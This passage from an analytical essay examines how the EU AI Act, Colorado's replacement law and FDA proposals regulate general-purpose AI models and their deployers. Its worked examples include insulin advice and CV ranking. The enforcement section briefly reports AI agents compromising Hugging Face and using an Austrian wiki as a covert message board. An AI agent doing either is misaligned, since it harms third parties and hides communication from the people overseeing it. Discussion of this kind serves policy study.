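- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
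- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if following the instructions may create a risk
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them at work

Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. An employer must therefore tell job applicants if it uses such a system to rank them. Article 26 does not require a hospital to tell patients about a diagnostic system that is high-risk only through medical device law, though other laws may.

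Several of these duties depend on the provider's instructions. This works for a dedicated CV-ranking product, because its provider has to explain how accurate the product is and how to oversee it. But if a general assistant's provider excludes recruitment, it gives deployers no instructions about ranking applicants beyond prohibiting it.

Deployers will need to work out which tier each system is in and keep records that show how they use and monitor it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by someone who helps deployers prepare for the Act, describes teams that spend weeks debating whether they are a provider or a deployer and then stop before doing this work.

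### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, whom it could harm and what they will do if harm occurs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, a copy of the Act's text, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. It covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.

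A private recruitment agency therefore doesn't usually need such an assessment for its ranking system. A public hospital needs one if it uses AI to rank applicants for nursing jobs, but not if it diagnoses patients with a device that is classed as high-risk only under device law.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, open for comments until 15 January 2027. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version and send the results to the supervising authority.

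The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment that already covers the same point. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that deployers could use this as a shortcut and narrow the assessment to data protection. The concern is reasonable, because a welfare office can handle personal data properly and still wrongly refuse people benefits. The final questionnaire could reduce the problem by including separate questions about such harms.

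### Staff literacy under Article 4

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its tier. Until July 2026, it required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

The European Parliament and Council say the old duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller companies. EDRi considers the change a weakening of safeguards. The old wording was already vague because the Act never defined a sufficient level of AI literacy, but a regulator will now find it harder to fault an organisation that offered its staff only one short webinar. This matters most for general assistants without a high-risk purpose, because Article 26 doesn't apply to the organisations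 that use them.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on much heavier duties by changing what a system is for. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk replaces the original provider as the provider of that specific system.

In Schnurr's example, a company becomes a provider when it sends a general system batches of CVs with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if HR staff rank applicants themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr has the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand.

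Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of keeping duties proportionate. But a high threshold would be easy to exploit. If a recruiter drops half the candidates after reading the assistant's comparison, the assistant has influenced the decision much as a ranking would.

The European Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that should explain in more detail when a deployer becomes a provider. *Article 96* of the Act requires these guidelines (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but the Commission had apparently not published them by early December 2026.

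### A recruitment agency with six employees

Suppose the recruitment agency from the earlier example, which scores CVs with a general office assistant, has six employees and a turnover of €800,000. The assistant's provider rules out using it for recruitment in all its materials, but the agency draws up its shortlists from the scores. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency would be the provider of a high-risk system, and also its deployer because it uses the system. It would have to document roughly the following.

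| Subject | What the agency can document itself | What it can't know without the assistant's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | How recruiters use the scores, and what a low score means for an applicant | Failures the provider has already found |
| Data | The CVs and job descriptions it enters | What data the model learned from, and how well they represent different groups |
| Design | Its scoring criteria and instructions | How the provider built and adjusted the model |
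| Accuracy | Its tests on past applications | Whether the results will hold after the next update |
| Logs | Its own record of scores and decisions | Whether the assistant's records are complete |
| Human oversight | Who reviews the scores and can overrule them | Which errors other reviewers have tended to miss |

The agency would also need a quality management system, a plan for monitoring the system in use, an EU declaration of conformity, a CE marking and an entry in the EU database. It could carry out the conformity assessment itself, because the Act doesn't require an outside body for recruitment systems.

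The 2026 amendment lets small firms use a simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size. This reduces paperwork, but the agency would still lack the information in the table's last column.

Bertuzzi reports that fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For small firms, the Act caps fines at the lower of the two, so the agency could be fined at most €24,000.

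The agency could learn something about the model by testing it. For example, it could take old CVs, change only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and see whether the applicant still makes the shortlist. It wouldn't need to know anything about the training data. But suppose the change would cost one applicant in 50 their place. If the cases are independent, a test on forty CVs would miss the problem entirely about 45% of the time:

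0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

With 300 CVs, the chance of missing it would be about 0.2%. Because the model may give the same CV different scores, the agency would have to score each version several times. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider updated the model.

A sensible agency would probably buy a dedicated CV-ranking product instead. It would then be only a deployer, and the product's provider would have to do most of what the table lists. Article 25 may be useful mainly because it gives firms this reason to choose a product that someone has assessed for the job, though only if they know about the article.

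### People at home and unapproved use at work

Deployers' duties don't apply to people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity", according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. It would be unreasonable to fine a patient who asks an app about their own insulin for not keeping six months of logs, but the exemption leaves the patient with only the provider to rely on. If a visiting nurse asked the app the same question for work, the nurse's employer would at least have to support the nurse's AI literacy.

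More duties for deployers can't help this patient, and a provider that has consistently excluded medical uses may not have any high-risk duties either.

An employer could have duties because of how its staff use a model, but it may not know what they are doing. Bertuzzi imagines that Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, and an employee at one customer does it anyway. The employer could become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers realising. It might find out only when a rejected applicant requested their personal data and learned that the decision relied on AI. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Bertuzzi that these rules could be a "massive time bomb".

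An employer that had forbidden this use might argue that it isn't responsible, because the Act defines a deployer as someone using a system under their own authority. If regulators accepted that argument, applicants could lose their protection because of one line in a staff handbook. If regulators rejected it, they would hold employers responsible for conduct that can be hard to detect, as it was in the Victorian case.

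Regulators could instead consider whether the employer trained its staff, offered an approved tool and checked for signs of unapproved use. Schnurr wants the forthcoming guidance to cover systems that employees gradually come to use for high-risk purposes in their everyday work.

### How exclusions shift the duties

When a customer becomes the provider by changing a system's purpose, the original provider normally has to help. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The six-person agency lacks much of this information and access.

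But the original provider doesn't have to help if it "has clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The provider of the agency's assistant has done so by excluding recruitment, so the agency has a provider's duties but no right to help under this rule. The exception is reasonable, since a company that has told customers not to rank applicants shouldn't have to pay to help those who do.

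Larger customers have more choice. Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, told Bertuzzi that the most advanced AI adopters already examine providers' acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences. A bank might persuade a supplier to permit a high-risk use and provide the necessary documents, while a small agency usually has to accept the standard terms.

### How far contracts and information duties help

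Contracts can narrow some of these gaps. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies this rule covers, and the AI Office may publish free template contract terms. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) lists stronger cooperation duties among the amendment's main changes. Developers of general-purpose models must also document them for firms that build on them, under separate rules.

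Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses. Schnurr says it is therefore unclear whether such a supplier must still help when its system becomes part of a high-risk one. If it must, the agency could ask for a written agreement despite the exclusion. But the supplier might say the agency is breaking the supplier's terms, and close the account.

The original provider also may not know that anyone needs its help. Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for a firm to notify the original provider when it changes a system's purpose, and a provider with thousands of customers can't easily monitor them all. A provider that doesn't know the agency ranks CVs is unlikely to warn it about known failures in CV ranking. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may prefer limited duties on suppliers. But small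 customers would also benefit from clearer rules.

Contracts help most when the buyer says what it will use the model for and can choose another supplier. A medical software firm, for example, can refuse to build on a model until it gets the test results it needs. A patient at home can't negotiate, nor can an employer that doesn't know the model is being used.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and also required annual impact assessments. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, critics objected to its broad scope, its potential burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than two months before the original was due to apply.

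Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still disclose their use of automated tools in consequential decisions and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists human review among the remaining protections.

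Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that Colorado's new duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. People who get an adverse outcome are entitled to further disclosures. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), an adverse outcome is one that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms, such as a higher price or lower pay. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* notes that the law also protects job applicants.

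Rules based on whether a tool influences a decision could suit general-purpose models better than rules based on the provider's declared purpose. If an agency uses a general assistant to shortlist applicants, the assistant influences the decision regardless of what its developer intended. However, Colorado now requires much less of the agency. Applicants may learn that a tool affected their rejection, but the agency no longer has to assess in advance whether the tool discriminates.

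None of these new duties applied in early December 2026. According to Skadden, the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general has completed the required rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

### Doctors and lawyers in the United States

The FDA can regulate the maker of a medical device, but it has little power over how doctors use one. Federal law bars the agency from interfering when a health professional prescribes or administers a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A doctor can therefore use a cleared device outside its intended use, much as doctors can prescribe drugs off-label. The FDA has even less power over a doctor who consults an ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot may not be a device and the agency doesn't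 license doctors.

State medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. Courts can also hold a doctor liable for harm caused by following a chatbot's advice if a competent colleague wouldn't have followed it. The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI.

In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association advised lawyers who use generative AI to understand the tool's limits, protect clients' confidential information and check its output. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task, so the lawyer in effect decides how risky each use is. In 2023, a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, without having to decide what OpenAI had intended ChatGPT for.

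Professional duties can therefore cover uses that no provider declared and no employer approved. But boards and courts usually act only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. The New York lawyers' opponents looked for the cited cases and couldn't find them, whereas a patient rarely has anyone checking the doctor's sources. Recruiters also make decisions that matter a great deal to other people, but they generally don't need a licence that a board could take away.

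## Rules that apply to the model itself

A hospital, a doctor or a small recruitment agency can decide how to use a general-purpose model, but they can't retrain it or see what its developer trained it on. The AI Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which gives developers duties that apply no matter what people use the model for.

The chapter was a late addition. Boine and Rolnick trace the Act's original approach to a 2020 white paper, in which the European Commission judged an AI application by its sector and intended use. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the developer of a model with no particular use had almost no duties.

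### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

In 2022, EU governments considered imposing most of the high-risk duties on providers of general-purpose systems unless they excluded high-risk uses. The governments' June draft added that an exclusion wouldn't count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

OpenAI objected in a white paper it sent to EU officials that September. It argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put the language model to high-risk uses. The company said it already controlled such uses. For example, it wouldn't support a customer who wanted GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job, but it might support one who wanted help drafting job adverts. It also warned that the misuse clause would discourage providers from studying misuse, since a provider that found any could lose its exemption. It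 proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, regularly assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

The warning was fair, because the clause would have given providers the same reason to avoid looking that the naphtha importer had in the US customs case. OpenAI's proposal would also have required more of providers than paragraph 12 of the Commission's current draft guidelines, which requires only that their exclusions be clear and consistent.

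Other companies wanted no such rules. BSA (2022) led a statement by ten industry associations that urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They said including it would put "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and harm open-source development.

ChatGPT came out two months later, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that its popularity surprised EU legislators. In April 2023, a group of researchers and policy specialists argued for duties on developers in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023). They argued that some faults, such as a tendency to produce hate speech or repeat private phone numbers, come from a model's training data and design. A CV-screening tool and a poetry tool built on the same model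 would both inherit these faults, and the firms selling those tools usually can't inspect the data. The group also opposed letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, because this would leave all the responsibility with smaller firms that had less money and less access to the model.

The European Parliament's June 2023 text didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but it gave separate duties to providers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. These duties included assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights on OpenAI: "They got what they asked for." However, Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar things, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's lobbying paper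 mattered.

The dispute resumed in the autumn, when negotiators discussed stricter duties for the most capable models. In a position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google argued that the EU should regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses and leave the most advanced models to a code of practice. CCIA Europe and 14 other associations also asked the EU to regulate high-risk applications instead of the underlying technology.

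Italy, France and Germany largely agreed with the companies. In a joint paper from November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, they wrote that the risks lie in how AI systems are applied. The three governments proposed that developers publish model cards, short documents explaining how a model works and what its limits are. They wanted no sanctions at first, and they opposed having two tiers of foundation models.

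Negotiators rejected much of this in their December 2023 deal. Companies avoided having their models classified as high-risk, but the deal imposed binding duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and additional duties on developers of the most advanced models.

### Duties on every general-purpose model

Under Article 53 of the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document how it built and tested the model, and give this documentation to the authorities on request
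- give firms that build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

The second duty matters most for a firm that wants to build an insulin adviser. An annex to the Act lists what the firm should get, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the size and format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The firm would learn how much of a patient's history fits into one request, but it wouldn't necessarily learn how often the model gets a dose wrong, because the annex doesn't require error rates for particular uses.

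If a developer withholds required information, a firm that builds on its model can complain to the European Commission, which describes the channel in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complaint can't be anonymous, which may put off a firm whose product depends on the developer.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Companies that haven't signed still have the same duties, but they have to demonstrate compliance in another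 way.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Systemic risk is large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

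The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten million billion billion. A common estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that the developer adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

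The threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Legislators chose it because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate a run's size before the model exists. A model above the threshold is only presumed to have these capabilities, and its provider can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, after considering things like its test results and number of users, and it can change the threshold.

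Google objected in its position paper that compute is a poor measure of risk. Two developers could use the same amount, but only one might test its model thoroughly. Smaller models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones, which can make them more capable than their training compute suggests. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, though it acknowledged that suitable tests weren't yet well established.

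The threshold mainly determines which developers have to evaluate their models, and the careful and careless developers in Google's example would both have to. It is not a safety rating, so these objections are not decisive. The smaller models are a more serious problem, because the Commission has to notice them before it can designate them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can now act through the AI Office to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its questions.

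The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly ones not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Some requests concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency.

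Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents tested the new powers early. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this. The Commission wouldn't say when it had received the report. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases. No fine or order to change a model had been reported by then.

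The AI Office may also have too few staff to handle many such cases. Soares reports that it has 145 employees, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That focus seems sensible for the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, but it would leave little time to check whether a smaller developer's documentation is good enough for a medical software firm.

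### Broad but shallow

Wang and colleagues consider models poor targets for regulation, because rules that cover every use come out broad but shallow. They find a similar difficulty with testing. Someone testing a CV-ranking tool knows its inputs and intended outputs, but a general model has no single task to test, and its performance changes with the instructions and extra training that other firms give it. A good score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that an insulin adviser built on the model will work well when users misspell their medicines and forget to mention a meal.

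They also warn that companies can design around technical rules. The EU restricted crops genetically modified with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce similar commercial traits with comparable or greater risks. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run at 9 × 10^24 operations and improve the model in ways that don't count towards the threshold.

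This criticism fits the Act's documentation duties well, since they cover almost every general-purpose model and require little information about any particular use. It applies less to the systemic-risk duties, which require real testing, though only of a few models and mainly for a few kinds of danger.

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Martin Ebers claims that the category of general-purpose models departs from the Act's risk-based approach. This is largely right about the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. Providers have these duties because their models are general, however likely or severe the harm, and the copyright duty has little to do with safety. The claim is weaker for systemic risk, because the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, without mentioning declared use. A model that makes it much easier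 for a novice to grow a dangerous pathogen raises the probability of a very severe harm, whatever use its provider declares.

### Reasons to regulate the developer anyway

A list of high-risk uses can't capture dangers that no developer would state as a product's purpose, such as helping people make biological weapons. Wang and colleagues accept this and would allow rules based on a technology's properties as a last resort, on three conditions. Rules on uses must be demonstrably impractical; the harm must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its drawbacks. They suggest that biological weapons and sexual images of real people made without their consent could meet these conditions.

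A defect in a model can also reach every product built on it. Suppose a model misplaces a decimal point in one dosing answer in a thousand, and 200 firms build medical products on it. If each firm tests the model with 300 dosing questions, and the errors are independent, the chance that a given firm sees the mistake at least once is:

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

About 148 of the 200 firms would miss the mistake, although together they would have asked 60,000 questions. If the developer asked 5,000 questions itself, it would have a 99.3% chance of finding the mistake and could warn all 200 firms. This is a strong argument for testing upstream, but that testing works only if the developer thinks to test doses, which the Act doesn't specifically require.

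Product makers can address some of these defects themselves. Gebru and colleagues say that risks inherent in a model "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", meaning in the products built on it. That is plausible for private data the model has memorised, since a product maker can filter the outputs but can't remove the data from the model. It is less plausible for dosing errors. UpDoc reportedly leaves the calculation to a fixed algorithm, so its maker doesn't need the language model to be good at arithmetic.

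It can also be unclear who caused a defect. In US product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable if the component itself is defective or if the supplier played a substantial part in integrating it. Wang and colleagues explain that this rule is hard to apply to models because a firm that gives a model extra training changes the component itself. If the model then gets a dose wrong, a court would have to work out whether the original or the extra training caused the error. They don't conclude from this that developers should be exempt, because developers keep access to the core of the model and every product maker depends on a few developers.

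### Master files at the FDA

US device law has no equivalent of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and the FDA normally can't regulate such a model as a device. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency raises the idea of voluntary master files for foundation models. A master file is a confidential set of documents that a supplier gives to the FDA. Suppliers of plastics and coatings already use master files to support their customers' applications without revealing their formulas to those customers.

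A model developer could file information about its training data, tests and updates with the FDA in the same way. It would authorise particular device makers to refer to the file, and the FDA could consult it when reviewing their products. The developer would have to compile the information only once, however many firms built on the model. The FDA wouldn't approve the model itself, so each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

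Developers may have little reason to submit a file to the FDA. Medical devices are a small part of the market for a general model, and a developer can already sell to device makers without a file. To submit one, it would have to prepare the documents, trust the agency with trade secrets and update the file whenever the model changed, which could be every few months. It might also worry that the FDA would treat a file written to support medical products as evidence that the developer intended the model for medical use. The FDA could reduce this worry by stating that it wouldn't.

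Device makers might give developers the missing incentive to submit a master file by preferring models that have one, especially if a file shortened the FDA's review. But device makers would still rely on documents they can't read. If the file showed that the model handled children's doses badly, the FDA would know, but the maker of a children's insulin adviser might not. The FDA could ask that maker for more tests, but it couldn't simply pass on the developer's results.

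### How much this helps with the insulin question

The model rules currently do very little for someone who asks a general chat app how much insulin to take before dinner. The documentation goes to authorities and to firms that build on the model, and the public summary of training content doesn't help a patient judge whether an answer is correct.

The systemic-risk duties seem more promising, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health. In the earlier example, a model answering 10,000 insulin questions a week with a 5% error rate would give 500 wrong answers. But systemic risk has to be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and a wrong dose usually results from a lack of capability. As a model improves, it becomes more useful to someone planning a cyberattack, but it should make fewer mistakes about insulin. A small, cheap model far below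 the compute threshold could therefore be more dangerous for this patient than a more capable one.

Incident reporting may help somewhat. If a person died after injecting a wrong dose suggested by a model with systemic risk, the provider might have to report the death, and the AI Office could then demand changes that would protect everyone who used the model. However, the provider would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the conversation, which would be hard because the chat record normally ends before the injection.

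A firm that sells a dedicated insulin adviser gains more from the model rules than a patient who uses a general chat app. The firm can get documents about the model, complain if they are missing and, in the United States, perhaps refer to a master file. But its product already has a declared medical use and falls under device law. The model rules therefore help most where the use-based tiers already work, and they leave the patient almost as dependent on the provider's choices as before.

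## Proposals to classify something other than the product's purpose

A product's declared purpose is a poor basis for a risk tier when one chat app answers questions about both giving a toast and taking insulin. Four kinds of proposal would instead classify the situation in which people use a product, its performance in tests, how the company behind it manages risk, or the company itself.

### Risk scenarios

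In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue that the AI Act sorts systems mainly by their technology and broad field of application, so its duties can be too strict or too lenient for what a system does. They propose assessing concrete scenarios instead, using a method from climate research.

The method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. It treats risk as the result of several factors together, since the same storm does more damage to a crowded flood plain than to an empty coast. Applied to AI, the extended version has four determinants:

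- Hazard is the source of harm, such as biased training data or a model whose workings nobody can inspect.
- Exposure is what could suffer, including rights such as privacy as well as health.
- Vulnerability is what makes the people exposed easier to harm, such as poor health or little education.
- Response is whatever reduces the risk, such as human oversight or existing data protection law.

Each determinant has "drivers", the individual factors behind it. The effects of these drivers can add up, or they can compound, as when unrepresentative data are combined with a model that has learned its training examples too closely. One driver can also set off another in a cascade. The assessment also includes risks from outside the system, such as unclear liability rules, and risks that regulation creates, such as the loss of a useful product after a ban.

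*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) links the determinants to the probability and severity of harm. Harm becomes more likely as hazards grow and less likely as responses improve. It becomes more severe when the hazard is more intense, the asset more sensitive and the person more vulnerable.

Suppose a patient with diabetes who lives alone asks a chat app how much insulin to take with a plate of pasta. The app doesn't know how much insulin this patient needs per gram of carbohydrate, so it guesses. The patient can't tell that the number is a guess, and this vulnerability compounds the hazard. The hazard could also cascade, since low blood sugar causes confusion and a confused patient may be unable to call for help. In a second scenario, a diabetes nurse asks the same question in a clinic, with the patient's chart open and glucose within reach.

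Suppose, using invented numbers, that the app is wrong 5% of the time in both scenarios. The patient follows 90% of the wrong answers, and each one followed causes 10,000 units of harm. The nurse follows only 5% of them, and each one followed causes 2,000 units because someone can treat the patient at once. The average harm per answer is then 450 units in the patient's scenario and 5 in the nurse's.

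- patient alone: 0.05 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 450 units
- nurse in a clinic: 0.05 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 5 units

The expected harm differs by a factor of 90, although the app and the question are the same. This arithmetic is much simpler than the method of Novelli and colleagues, which also uses a proportionality test from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to weigh the values on each side. A restriction passes the test if it helps at all, no milder one would work as well, and its benefit justifies the harm to other values. Blocking every insulin question would probably fail the second condition if the app could pass the patient to a reliable dose calculator instead.

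The toast would be low-risk in almost any scenario. The risk from the blood test would depend on whether the person has a doctor to ask, and the risk from the job applications on whether the manager reads them. Legislators would name the most important drivers, national authorities would build the scenarios, and providers and deployers would have the resulting tier's duties. Novelli and colleagues also suggest that deployers could use the method to dispute a high-risk classification or to manage their own risks. They consider both more feasible than re-sorting the Act's tiers.

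The main objection is the amount of work the method takes. Four uses, five kinds of user, four settings and three levels of safeguards already make 240 scenarios. Novelli and colleagues accept that the method could deter investment at first. They would limit the drivers for each field in Annex III, automate part of the assessment and start with a few deployers of less risky systems. That would help, but with few enough drivers the scenarios would start to resemble a longer Annex III. The method also requires someone to know how the model is being used. A hospital knows whether a nurse or a patient is typing, but the operator of a chat app usually has to rely on what the user says.

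### Testing competence

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper starts from a different problem, which is that a generative device's range of inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional software testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Medical schools similarly can't test students on every possible patient, so they examine general competences and then watch the students practise.

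The FDA is considering a similar approach for devices. A maker would first run benchmarks, which are tests without patients, and then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions. The amount of testing would depend on the device's intended use and risk. Innolitics lists the ten benchmark elements, and the last column here adds a possible test of each for an insulin adviser.

| Element | What it covers | Possible test |
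|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sending people for care in time, but not sending everyone | The user mentions vomiting halfway through a chat |
| Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation and drift without refusing too much | The user starts asking about a child's dose |
| Handling uncertainty | Not sounding sure when the evidence is disputed or outdated | A glucose reading conflicts with the user's symptoms |
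| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | The user has started taking steroids, which raise blood sugar |
| Gathering information | Asking the right questions before reaching a conclusion | The user doesn't say what they are eating |
| Calculation | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | The user types "15" without a unit |
| Communication | Clear, kind language that doesn't pressure people or invite blind trust | The user confuses background and mealtime insulin |
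| Reliability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions | The same question in twenty different wordings |
| Performance across groups | Accents, dialects, literacy and demographics | A spoken question in a strong regional accent |
| Acting safely, for agents | Safe plans, noticing tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The glucose meter stops sending readings |

Staying within scope is the element most relevant to general-purpose models. Its tests would include emotional manipulation, like the intern's plea in the study by Weissman and colleagues, and conversations that drift over many messages. Refusing too much also counts as a failure, so a maker couldn't pass by having the device refuse everything. But the test requires a defined scope. An insulin adviser has one, whereas almost nothing is out of scope for a general assistant. The FDA's approach therefore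 still relies on intended use to choose the tests and define a pass.

The device maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The FDA also recognises weaknesses in public benchmarks. For example, a model's training data may have included the answers, or every model may already score near the top.

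Clinical confirmation could take five forms, from the least to the most demanding:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs don't affect anyone's care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play the patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
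5. In a prospective study, researchers follow patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says that not every device would need the fifth. It suggests judging open-ended answers against standards such as the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The second standard seems risky for a popular product because a device can repeat one mistake with every patient who asks, while different doctors make different mistakes.

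Lenz is not convinced that the approach is very new, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz also points out that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should work out pass marks for a device whose outputs vary, a question Lenz thinks should arguably come before the others.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

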